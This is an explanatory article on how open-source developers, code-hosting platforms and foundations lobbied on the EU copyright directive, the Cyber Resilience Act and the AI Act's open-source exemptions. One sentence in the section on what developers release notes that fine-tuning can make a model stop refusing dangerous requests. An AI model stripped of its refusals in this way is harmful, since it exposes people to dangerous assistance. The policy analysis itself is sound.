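# How open-source developers and code-hosting platforms have shaped AI regulation

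## Open-source AI, its advocates and their earlier campaigns

Open-source artificial intelligence (AI) is AI published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. The practice comes from software, where volunteers, companies and universities have shared code on such terms for decades. Since 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, open-source AI developers, the platforms that host their work and the nonprofits that represent them have lobbied on most major AI laws in Europe and the United States. They have asked for exemptions, narrower definitions, and duties that fall on whoever sells or deploys a system instead of whoever publishes its parts. They developed this approach in two European campaigns, one over copyright between 2017 and 2019 and one over cybersecurity between 2022 and 2024.

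### What a developer releases

A modern AI model is built around a very large set of numbers called weights, which store what the model has learned. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly. The code consists of the programs that train the model and the shorter ones that run it. The training data is the text, images or other material that supplied the examples. To use a finished model, a person needs the weights and the code that runs them. The training data matters to someone who wants to rebuild the model or check what it learned from.

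Developers release different combinations of these parts, and many publish the weights but not the data. "Open weights" means that anyone can download the weights, whatever the licence. People dispute whether such a model also counts as open source.

Most people use AI as a hosted service. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and sends back only the answers to users' requests. It can read or refuse a request, add a filter, replace the model overnight or close the account. People who download the weights and run the model themselves are not subject to these controls. They can run the model offline, which lets a clinic, for example, process patient notes without sending them to anyone. They can keep the same version for years, or study how its internal numbers respond to a given input. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, and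 publish the result as a derivative model. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning to paying users too, but on the company's servers and under its checks. The largest open models need hardware that few individuals own, so in practice much of this freedom belongs to firms, universities and people who rent computers by the hour.

### Laws written for one company with one product

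Safety laws tend to be written with hosted AI in mind. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how many proposals tacitly assume that a single firm builds the product, decides who gets it and can steer its later use. Several parts of that assumption don't hold for open development.

Shared authorship is one reason that laws placing duties on "the manufacturer" are hard to apply to open-source software. *European Copyright reform* (2017), a white paper by the Brussels think tank OpenForum Europe and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), reports that more than 13,500 developers from over 1,300 companies contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, in about eleven years. Under such a law, one of the contributors would have to answer for the work of collaborators they cannot command. OpenForum Europe later raised this objection to the EU's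 cybersecurity bill.

Another difficulty is that open developers cannot recall copies. A company can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once. An upstream developer, meaning one who publishes a component or model for others to build on, can delete the original file, but the copies on other people's machines keep working. The licence is also meant to last. Slater calls the permission durable, meaning that people who have built on open software can rely on the original developer not to withdraw it. A duty to withdraw a product or cut off a misbehaving user therefore requires a power that neither the technology nor the licence gives an open developer.

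California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 shows how the mismatch comes about. It requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft have the accounts and staff to do this, but some volunteer-run versions of Linux have no central accounts. The wording also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. Slater reports that, after open-source groups complained, legislators revised the text to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

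None of this settles how much the law should require of open developers. Developers who cannot recall a model still have full control of it until they release it, so lawmakers could reasonably impose duties before release. Slater wants each actor's obligations to depend on what that actor knows and controls, which leaves room for requiring developers to test models before release but much less for requiring them to police models afterwards.

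### Who the advocates are

GitHub and Hugging Face do much of the lobbying. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest code-hosting platform, where developers store, share and jointly edit software. It counted over 94 million developers in January 2023. Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Both platforms depend on uploads from people they do not employ, so a rule that makes hosts responsible for uploads affects them directly.

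The nonprofit developers are smaller. EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers, trains language models and publishes them in full. LAION, based in Germany, publishes large collections of links to captioned images, which others have used to train image generators.

The advocates also include foundations and campaign groups. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences. The Linux Foundation hosts Linux and many other projects, and its members include large technology companies. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for an open internet, Creative Commons writes licences for sharing text, images and other works, and Open Future is a European think tank on shared digital resources. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, gives free-software projects a legal home and enforces their licences.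 In Brussels, OpenForum Europe, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, have often done the day-to-day advocacy.

Some companies that release model weights also take part in this advocacy: Meta, which published the Llama language models; Mistral, a French developer of language models; Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators; and the chipmaker Nvidia. These groups differ a good deal in what they stand to earn from the rules they seek.

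Open-source advocates work in shifting coalitions. GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future produced a joint policy paper for the last round of talks on the AI Act in 2023. GitHub introduced the paper in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. In summer 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights. Such coalitions do not represent every open-source developer. In *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, a Dutch nonprofit that writes software for internet infrastructure, warns that policymakers who find the community neatly organised are probably hearing only from its industry side.

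### Telling influence from coincidence

Advocates like to claim victories, and officials like to be seen to have listened. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence when a bill changes:

1. Did advocates ask for the change before lawmakers made it?
2. Did the text move towards the request, and how far?
3. Who else asked for it?
4. Does anyone inside the process confirm the cause?

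A hypothetical case shows why the first two are not enough. A parliament is drafting a bill that would require every developer of an image generator to keep user records for five years. In February, the data-protection authority tells the committee that keeping records for that long would breach privacy law. In March, an association of open-source developers asks the committee to delete the clause, arguing that nobody can keep such records for a model that strangers run at home. The committee deletes it in May, and the association announces a win, but the chair's note gives the breach of privacy law as the only reason. The association's request came before the deletion and matched it exactly, but the committee would have deleted the clause without it.

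If the chair had given no reason, the most one could say is that either letter, or both together, could have caused the change in wording. A legislator's private note from the time is stronger evidence of a letter's influence than a compliment to an audience of developers years later. Silence proves little, because most officials never explain in public why a phrase changed.

### The copyright directive

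In September 2016 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a new copyright directive. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then had to agree on a text. Article 13 was aimed at sites that depend on uploaded music and video. It covered any service that stored and gave the public access to "large amounts of works" uploaded by users, and it required measures such as "effective content recognition technologies", or upload filters. EU law protects computer programs by copyright as literary works, so on a plain reading GitHub, its rival GitLab and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow were full of protected works.

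OpenForum Europe and FSFE explained in a September 2017 white paper why filters work badly for code. Software projects are built from other projects, so a false alarm that removes one file can break every program that depends on it. A matching tool also often misses infringement in code. Two common licences, the GPL and the BSD licence, both allow programmers to pass code on, but shipping GPL code in a product under the BSD licence alone breaks the GPL's terms. Detecting that breach requires a person to read the licences. A board member of KDE, a desktop software project, said in the paper that KDE would probably have to move most of its infrastructure out of the EU if the article applied to it.

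The white paper mainly called for the EU to delete Article 13 or bring it into line with existing EU rules, which shield hosts from liability for uploads they do not know to be illegal. CREATe's *GitHub call for Article 13 amendments* quotes GitHub's vice president for law and policy, who wanted the article struck out or "at least tailored to exclude software development". The advocates won this narrower exclusion in stages.

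| Date | Text | Code platforms excluded from Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Commission's proposal | None |
| April 2018 | Council and Parliament drafts | "non-for-profit open source software developing platforms" |
| September 2018 | Parliament's position | "open source software developing platforms" |
| February 2019 | Agreed text | "open source software developing and sharing platforms" |

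The words "non-for-profit" would have made the first exclusion nearly useless to GitHub, a commercial company. It complained in *EU policymakers respond to developers on upload filters* (2018) that most open-source development happens on platforms run for profit. After Parliament dropped the limit in September, GitHub turned to the Council and, in *EU copyright update* (2018), urged developers to write to their governments. The final directive exempts code platforms from the filter duty even if they are run for profit, but exempts online encyclopedias and educational and scientific repositories only if they are not.

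GitHub did not get the wider exclusion it had backed, which also named software archives and repositories and was close to amendments by Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament (MEP). GitHub's *How developers can defend open source from the EU copyright proposal* (2018) reports that the legal affairs committee, the liberal group and the centre-right group had all settled on the shorter phrase. Article 13 itself, which the white paper had called for rewriting or deleting, became law for services outside the exclusion.

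The campaign does well on the four questions. The white paper came out seven months before the first exclusions that GitHub reported, and each later version moved closer to GitHub's request. Other organisations asked too. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, made the same point about for-profit platforms to the Council, and Mozilla and the software company Red Hat had put their names to the white paper. DIGITALEUROPE also said it knew of no calls for code repositories to pay rights holders more. That helps to explain the campaign's success, because the exclusion took little from the music and film companies that wanted Article 13, so legislators could grant it easily.

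Confirmation from inside the legislative process is weaker. In *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019), GitHub says policymakers admitted they had not been thinking about software when they drafted the proposal. That is believable and fits a text whose wording covered code by accident, but the account comes from the company that benefited. Reda, an MEP from 2014 to 2019 and a critic of upload filters, openly supported GitHub's case and cited its objections while the bill was under debate. Reda later became GitHub's director of developer policy, so the endorsement is more a sign of how close the two sides were than independent evidence. On balance, the advocates very probably caused the carve-out, and GitHub's complaint is the most likely reason that it covers companies.

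GitHub immediately drew on this experience in the United States. According to GitHub (2019), in April 2019 it told the US Copyright Office how it had secured the "carveout", offered to share its experience of Brussels, and warned against changing the American rules that protect hosts. The copyright campaign already had the elements of later AI campaigns: showing lawmakers that a general phrase unintentionally covers open development, offering substitute wording, and having developers write to their own representatives.

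### The Cyber Resilience Act

The second campaign concerned a safety law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to remove known weaknesses before sale, fix new ones afterwards, and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The Commission's draft of September 2022 dealt with open source in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read a law but creates no duties or rights itself. Recital 10 of *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) left out open-source programs made and supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity", but gave charging for technical support as one sign of commercial activity. A nonprofit such as NLnet Labs, which gives its software away and sells support for it, could therefore have a manufacturer's duties.

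Objections came quickly. *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022), an analysis for the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the open internet, appeared in October 2022. Two detailed submissions followed on 23 January 2023. GitHub's *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023) offered line-by-line replacement wording. OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), which OSI, the Eclipse Foundation and three business associations supported, argued that the draft suited only a company that writes all its code privately. It also warned that Europeans could lose access to security fixes from developers abroad who had no interest in complying.

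Set beside the proposal and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) as adopted, the January requests fared unevenly.

| Point | Proposal, 2022 | Requests, January 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which open-source software is covered | Any supplied in a commercial activity | GitHub: only a "paid or monetised product" | Only software that its manufacturer monetises |
| Paid technical support | A sign of commerce | Should not count | A sign of commerce if the price goes beyond actual costs |
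| Donations | Not mentioned | GitHub: should not count | May count above costs; do not count without an intention to profit |
| Place of the open-source exclusion | Recital | An article | Recital |
| Code-hosting platforms | Possibly "distributors" | Clarify that hosting differs from distribution | Hosting alone does not make a platform a distributor |
| Foundations that support projects | No separate category | Exemption; no separate category proposed | "Open-source software stewards" with light duties |

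The Act's main novelty is the steward, shown in the last row. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. The drafters had in mind bodies like the Eclipse Foundation, which looks after software that thousands of companies build into their own products. A steward must write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities. It may not attach the CE mark. Market authorities can require it to correct failings but cannot fine it, as Lasota points out in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*.

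Neither January submission proposed such a category. The closest idea was OpenForum Europe's suggestion that a third party, separate from manufacturers and distributors, could review a program and take on the compliance work, which is a different role from the steward's. In April 2023 a dozen open-source organisations, including OSI and Linux Foundation Europe, signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They asked to be consulted and warned of a "chilling effect", but did not propose a legal category either. Lawmakers seem to have created the steward category to address a problem that advocates had described, which was that foundations matter too much to security to ignore but do not fit the role of manufacturer. The category was a relief for foundations compared with the 2022 draft, but it gave them new duties instead of the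 exemption they had wanted.

The case for influence is stronger for the clearer exclusion, because the requests came first and the adopted text moved towards most of them. The shared word "monetised" is weaker evidence than it seems, since the Commission's own draft already contained "monetises". Support also came from outside the open-source world. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, wanted an exemption for open-source projects that nonprofits or very small businesses provide.

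This time an official publicly confirmed that developers had influenced the law. Filipe Jones Mourão, who works on the Act at the Commission, told developers in February 2026 that "we heard you during the legislative process". He conceded that the original exclusion had perhaps been less clear than many would have liked and said the text had improved, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Implementing the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). However, he was speaking to the people he was crediting, at their own conference, and his remark was about the exclusion, so it does not show who thought of stewards. Lasota, writing as a scholar, also concludes that the joint intervention of open-source organisations "galvanised broad changes" in the law.

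Public signs at the time suggested that lawmakers were not listening to the open-source community. In July 2023 the Parliament's industry committee backed its version of the bill by 61 votes to 1, and ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* predicted that lawmakers would go on ignoring the community. That October the head of the Eclipse Foundation told heise online, a German technology news site, that the meeting offered in the open letter had not taken place. But by December negotiators had agreed on a text that the main foundations welcomed. The advocacy had continued out of public view. In *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*, OSI describes a group that OpenForum Europe convened regularly through 2023, and separate meetings with all three EU institutions.

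Most of the security duties moved downstream, to the companies that build open components into products for sale. Such a company must check the components it uses, deal with any weakness it finds, tell the maintainers and, where appropriate, give them the fix. GitHub had argued for this division of labour by citing Equifax, the American credit agency that lost the data of nearly 150 million people in 2017 after failing to install an available patch. The example supports placing a duty on the downstream company, but it is less relevant to a component whose unpaid maintainer has stopped looking for flaws. For such components, the Act provides voluntary security attestations, which anyone may pay for, including a manufacturer that uses the component.

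OSI had not wanted all open source excluded. During the negotiations, it warned in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that a blanket exclusion would invite "openwashing", where a company calls a product open to escape the rules. Small businesses that sell open-source products remained in scope as ordinary manufacturers, and some were angry about it. *Lost in Legislation* (Fermigier, 2024) argues that the Act showed a profound misalignment between EU policymakers and the firms that would bear its costs. The foundations, hobbyists and hosting platforms fared better in the negotiations than the small companies.

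Manufacturers have had to report exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and the remaining duties apply from late 2027. Who counts as a steward is still unclear. Mourão told his audience that a steward has to be a nonprofit, but recital 19 of the Act also mentions organisations that publish open-source software "in a business context". The same recital lists hosting source code as one kind of support a steward may give, so a platform that is not a distributor might still be a steward if it also plays a main part in keeping a project going. FSFE's *Addressing your questions about the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a question session in Brussels early that year, where the steward's role was among the things people were still unsure about.

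## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU negotiated its AI Act in the same years as the Cyber Resilience Act, and open-source advocates made the same case about both. They got narrow exemptions from the AI Act. The adopted Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but it keeps nearly all the rules for risky applications and gives no relief to developers of the most powerful models.

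The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and an AI system is a working application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 5 bans a few uses of AI systems, including social scoring. High-risk systems, for example in law enforcement or critical infrastructure, must pass a conformity assessment of their documentation, data and risk management before they go on sale. Article 50 sets transparency duties, such as requiring the maker of a chatbot to let people know they are talking to a machine. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. Duties for general-purpose models came later in the negotiations, and most of the argument about open source concerned them.

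### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention open source. Its definition of a provider applied "whether for payment or free of charge", so giving a system away did not exempt its developer. Developers who published only a model faced little regulatory risk, however. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper that EleutherAI and five other organisations issued in July 2023, reads the proposal as covering a model only once someone built it into a high-risk system.

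In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position that extended many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, "including as open source software". Under this position, the developer of a language model would have had duties before anyone had decided how to use the model.

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (September 2022), which the German MEP Axel Voss steered, proposed that the Act should not apply to open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or charged for them, including by charging for technical support. The provider's duties would then pass to whoever put the system into service. The committee reasoned that open-source licences already make users liable for what they do with the software, unless a company sells it to them as a service. This was the most generous version of the exemption,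 but it was only advice to the two committees in charge of the bill.

### Parliament's text and the coalition letter

By 23 March 2023 the lead committees had drafted their own exemption for "Free and Open Source AI components", meaning software, models and data under open licences. The Act would not apply to these components unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Uploading a component to an open repository would not count as putting it on the market. Developers would not have to help companies that built their components into products. The draft did encourage developers to publish model cards, which are short documents on how a model works and where it fails.

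The last sentence of the scope article removed much of the open-source exemption: "This exemption should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models". Such models would have to comply with a new Article 28b.

In April eight organisations wrote to Voss and three other MEPs asking them to delete that sentence. The signatories on Open Future's copy of the letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, are GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, OpenForum Europe, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. They called much of the remaining scope "well-reasoned" and accepted that commercial and high-risk systems should face requirements. They wrote that an earlier draft had struck the right balance.

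Their main example was a research project in which EleutherAI trained 16 language models to study how such models learn. For each model, it published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Article 28b would have required developers to register their models in an EU database. If every checkpoint counted as a model, EleutherAI would have needed 2,464 entries (16 × 154).

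The arithmetic is right if each model needed its own entry, but an authority could have accepted one entry for the whole family, and Parliament could have written such a rule in one line. The example shows that the drafters had not considered a release meant for researchers, but it is a much weaker reason to exempt every open general-purpose model, including a large company's best one.

The July paper made stronger objections to Article 28b. A quality management system requires a finished product to set standards for and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project usually has neither. Developers who train models on borrowed computers cannot measure the energy those computers use. There might be nobody left to keep a model's documentation for ten years, since EleutherAI itself worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. However, these difficulties come more from a lack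 of money and organisation than from openness, and a small closed start-up would share several of them.

Parliament kept the exclusion. The committees' text of 11 May renamed the models "foundation models" and applied Article 28b to them even under an open licence. One of its recitals still said that uploading components to a repository did not count as putting them on the market, and Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that the two passages were inconsistent. A recital cannot override an article, so the ambiguity would have left developers at risk. Open Future doubted that the exemption covered anything except components that do nothing by themselves. Muller and Rebrean, in *AIA Trilogue Topics*, worried instead that it was too wide, and asked whether Parliament was proposing a blanket exemption.

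The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. In July, GitHub's chief legal officer praised the "risk-based exemption for open-source developers" in *Fortune* (McKinley, 2023). That same month, GitHub signed the joint paper asking for changes to the exemption.

### From the December deal to the final text

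Parliament, Council and Commission spent the rest of the year negotiating. On 7 December, after the negotiators had talked through the night, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters reported on a leaked compromise under which the Act would not apply to free and open-source licences except in cases such as high-risk systems and banned uses. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, as European Sources Online records.

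| Version | What it lifted | From whom | Who got no relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Nothing by name | Nobody | Providers of high-risk systems, paid or free |
| Legal affairs committee, September 2022 | The whole Act, until use or payment | Publishers of open-source systems | Whoever put the system into service |
| Council, December 2022 | Nothing | Nobody | Developers of general-purpose AI, open source included |
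| Parliament's draft, March 2023 | The whole Act, and duties to help downstream companies | Developers of open-source components | Developers of general-purpose models; providers of high-risk, banned or transparency-duty systems |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | As in March | As in March | Developers of foundation models; the same system providers |
| Leaked compromise, December 2023 | The whole Act | Publishers under open-source licences | Providers of high-risk systems and banned uses, among others |
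| Final Act, 2024 | The whole Act for some systems; two documentation duties and an EU representative for models; written agreements for tools | Open-source developers of each | Developers of models with systemic risk; providers of high-risk, banned or transparency-duty systems |

Article 2(12) of the final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they reach the market or enter service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 or 50. AGORA's archive copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), gives the full text. The wording closely follows Parliament's March draft but replaces "components" with "systems". The exemption has little practical effect. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for the Linux Foundation's European branch, notes that it covers only minimal-risk systems, on which the Act imposes no real duties.

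Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its parts on the information and help they will give. People who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

The most important exemptions, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), apply only to general-purpose models released under an open licence, with public weights and public information on their architecture and use.

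| Duty of a general-purpose model's developer | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
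| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not arise | Applies |

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists only the first two as lifted. The exemption from the third is in Article 54(6), which Martel Innovate's *The Special Status of Free and Open-Source Software Within AI Development* quotes.

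Three recitals explain these rules. Recital 102 describes which licences qualify, a question that became a separate dispute. Under Recital 103, components that a developer sells or otherwise monetises do not qualify for the exemptions, but uploading a component to an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. Recital 104 explains that two duties remain because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or show how the developer respected copyright (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

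Advocates had argued for the exemption on the grounds that an open developer is not a seller. Recital 104 implies a different justification. It describes the lifted duties as transparency requirements, on the idea that someone who has published a model has already been transparent. This works fairly well for companies building on a model, which can download and test it, but badly for the technical documentation, because the weights don't show what safety tests the developer ran. The coalition's own paper says that training data, training methods and evaluation choices are "not immediately apparent" from a finished system, which makes documentation more important. Of the duties the Act lifted, documentation matters most for safety. An authority looking into an open model below the systemic-risk level can run the model, but it cannot count on finding a record of what the developer tested before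 release.

### The five requests of July 2023

The July paper was aimed at the last round of negotiations and made five requests.

| Request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Recital 103 defines them as a system's software and data, including models and tools; no article does | Partly won |
| Make clear that joint development and public repositories trigger no duties | Recital 103 says only that uploading is not monetisation; open general-purpose models keep two duties | Partly won |
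| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The AI Office exists, as part of the Commission and not as the separate body in Parliament's text | Partly won |
| Allow limited real-world testing within the research exception | Article 2(8) still excludes such testing; Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made and used solely for research | Partly won |
| Set proportionate, tiered duties for foundation models | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, extra duties above a threshold | Won |

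The second result is weaker than it looks. Parliament's recital had said that developing components together and uploading them was not "a placing on the market", but the final recital deals only with monetisation. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so it may still cover a company that gives away a model to win customers.

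The coalition's fourth request was to let developers offer public demonstrations of unfinished systems so that outsiders could look for faults. It had objected to Parliament's sentence excluding real-world testing, but the final Act kept that sentence almost word for word. The research exemption in Article 2(6) came from the Council's position, which the paper had praised.

The fifth result most closely matches the coalition's proposal. The coalition had proposed baseline duties for every foundation model on the market or in service, with heavier duties for models in commercial use or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The Act also has two tiers, and the Commission can change its threshold. Osborne's list of duties for open and closed models does not include the registrations and quality management systems that troubled EleutherAI.

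The Act's open-source exemption went further in some ways than the coalition had asked. The coalition's paper listed technical documentation and risk assessment among its baseline duties, including for open models once they were on the market or in service, but the exemption removed the documentation duty. It also removed the duty to appoint an EU representative, which none of the paper's five requests mentions.

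### Who brought the exemption about

Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), wrote in a discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, "I was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI", adding that this was in an earlier job, working for the EU.

Several documents are consistent with the claim. SFSCON's *Jordan Maris*, a speaker's biography from a free-software conference, describes three years as assistant to an MEP, campaigning for open source in the talks on the AI Act and other laws, but does not name the MEP. *Posts by Jordan Maris* is a set of articles on the website of Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal. One of them mentions negotiating in the legal affairs committee, which produced the exemption of September 2022.

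The wording is another clue. According to the committee's recital, open-source software contributes "between €65bn - €95bn" to the EU's GDP and "provides significant growth opportunities for the Union economy". The same sentence appears in Karen Melchior's amendment to the Product Liability Directive, as recorded in *Activities of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2022/0302(COD)* on Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's documents. A near-copy appears in an amendment to the Cyber Resilience Act, in Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2022/0272(COD)*. Parliament's March 2023 draft repeats the sentence with small changes, and the phrase about growth opportunities is also in recital 102 of the final Act.

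This evidence is good but circumstantial. Melchior's two amendments came after the committee's opinion, so the office could have copied someone else's sentence. The figure came from a Commission study that many advocates cited. Maris probably had a large part in the first exemption, but the claim is less convincing for the final one, which differs from it in almost every respect. In *Open Source in EU policy* (2024), slides for the same conference, Maris called the result "an imprecise exemption" that companies had exploited for openwashing.

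GitHub reports that it had spoken for open-source developers since 2021 and that its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt them. Its position paper, GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), is dated 20 October 2022, more than five weeks after the committee's opinion. GitHub may have made its case privately before then, and a Brookings article of August 2022, linked in the coalition letter, had already called the EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI counterproductive. Judging by these dates, the idea of an exemption owes at least as much to a sympathetic office inside Parliament as to organised lobbying. Lawmakers and advocates were closely connected, as they were in the case of Reda, who went from Parliament to GitHub after the copyright campaign.

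The influence of the April 2023 letter is easier to test, because it asked for one deletion before Parliament voted in May and June. Parliament did not make the deletion in either vote. Open general-purpose models gained their partial relief only in the last round of talks, which included national governments.

Some of those governments had their own reasons to weaken the model rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. A former French digital minister was advising Mistral, which had also lobbied to weaken the rules. Coulter and colleagues name Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha as open-source companies that had criticised the EU's plans.

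This campaign explains why Parliament had to compromise on models, since it could not pass the Act without the Council. It explains less well why open models got separate treatment, because the three governments wanted lighter rules for closed models too. The coalition had asked for that distinction between open and closed models. But its paper cannot explain why the technical documentation requirement was lifted, since the coalition had been willing to accept it. The waiver of the requirement to appoint an EU representative helps only developers based outside the EU, so it was of no use to Mistral.

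Most likely, the governments' resistance forced a compromise and the open-source organisations' proposals helped to shape it. This inference rests on the order of events and the similarity between the texts. No negotiator's account confirms it, so the evidence is weaker than for the Cyber Resilience Act, where a Commission official publicly credited the developers. The origin of Article 2(12) is clearer, because Parliament wrote its substance before the governments' campaign began. The Open Source Initiative's April 2025 letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, also describes the exemption as Parliament's addition to the Commission's draft.

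### Does the argument for exempting publishers hold?

Supporters of the exemption argue that someone who publishes a component should be exempt because publishing it is not selling a product, and because whoever later deploys it carries the legal duties.

The first premise is true of a student who uploads a small model and of a nonprofit that publishes research. It is doubtful for a company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services, and recital 103 partly accounts for this by excluding monetised components. Even where the premise is true, it is only weak support for the exemption, because a person can put others at risk without selling them anything, and product law attaches duties to sellers partly because they are easy to find and can pay.

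Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of duty. *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) gives the example of an open model that somebody installs in the control system of a power station. The danger comes from the use. The operator knows the station, can test the model in place and can decide against using it, so the high-risk duties belong with the operator. But the operator needs to know how the developer trained the model, and Parliament's text excused the developer from helping. An operator can respond by choosing only well-documented models, which gives developers some reason to write documentation even without a legal duty.

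A model whose hazards arise in training is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a very capable model on scientific papers and program code and publishes the weights, and the model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. The danger exists even if no downstream company builds anything with the model. Someone who runs it at home for personal, non-professional use is not a deployer under the Act. The second premise fails for this model because only the developer, not anyone downstream, could have tested it before release, filtered its training data or withheld it.

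Some deployers ignore the law. A recruitment agency might download an open model, use it to reject job applicants and never carry out the required assessment. The exemption's premise still holds on paper, because the law places that duty on the agency, and an authority that finds out can fine it. Putting the same duty on the model's publisher would hardly make the agency behave better. The exemption is a bigger problem when the deployer is anonymous or outside the EU, because the publisher cannot cut off the deployer's access and the people harmed have nobody to hold responsible.

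So the argument supports an exemption from duties that depend on how someone uses a model, but not from testing a dangerous model before release. The coalition partly agreed. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a statement accompanying the joint paper, says that open development should not make AI "fully exempt" and that it can make harmful uses available to more people.

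### Why models with systemic risk lost the exemption

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk when its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. These duties apply even to models with an open licence, because under Recital 104 an open and transparent release is not enough to excuse the developer. Publishing weights lets outsiders inspect a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested it. By the time outsiders find a serious danger, the model is already in circulation.

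The rule affects European open-weight developers as well as large American companies. Osborne, citing the research group Epoch AI, counts 25 models above the threshold in February 2025, including Mistral Large 2. The December compromise may have helped Mistral in other ways, but it did not exempt the company's largest models.

The coalition might have preferred a different boundary. Its paper applied the heavier duties to models above a threshold that were on the market or in service, and said that uploading a model to a repository did not count as either. On a strict reading, a volunteer group that published a very powerful model and did nothing more would have had no duties. The final Act has no such exemption for models above the threshold, at least when the release is part of a commercial activity.

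A threshold based on computing power is a crude measure of danger. It can cover a harmless large model but miss a smaller one that is very good at something harmful, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Developers of open-source models below the threshold have no general duty under the Act to look for dangerous abilities before publishing.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

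In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. The amending text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, does not change Articles 2(12), 53 or 54. The exemptions in the table above therefore still apply, and open models with systemic risk still get no relief.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(4) but kept its exception for open-source tools. It also added fines for breaching the article, which could matter to developers of open general-purpose models because the exception still doesn't cover them. Article 53(2) exempts these developers from giving information to companies that build on their models, yet Article 25(4) still requires suppliers to sign written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems. Developers have no obvious way to sign such agreements when people can download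 their models without contacting them.

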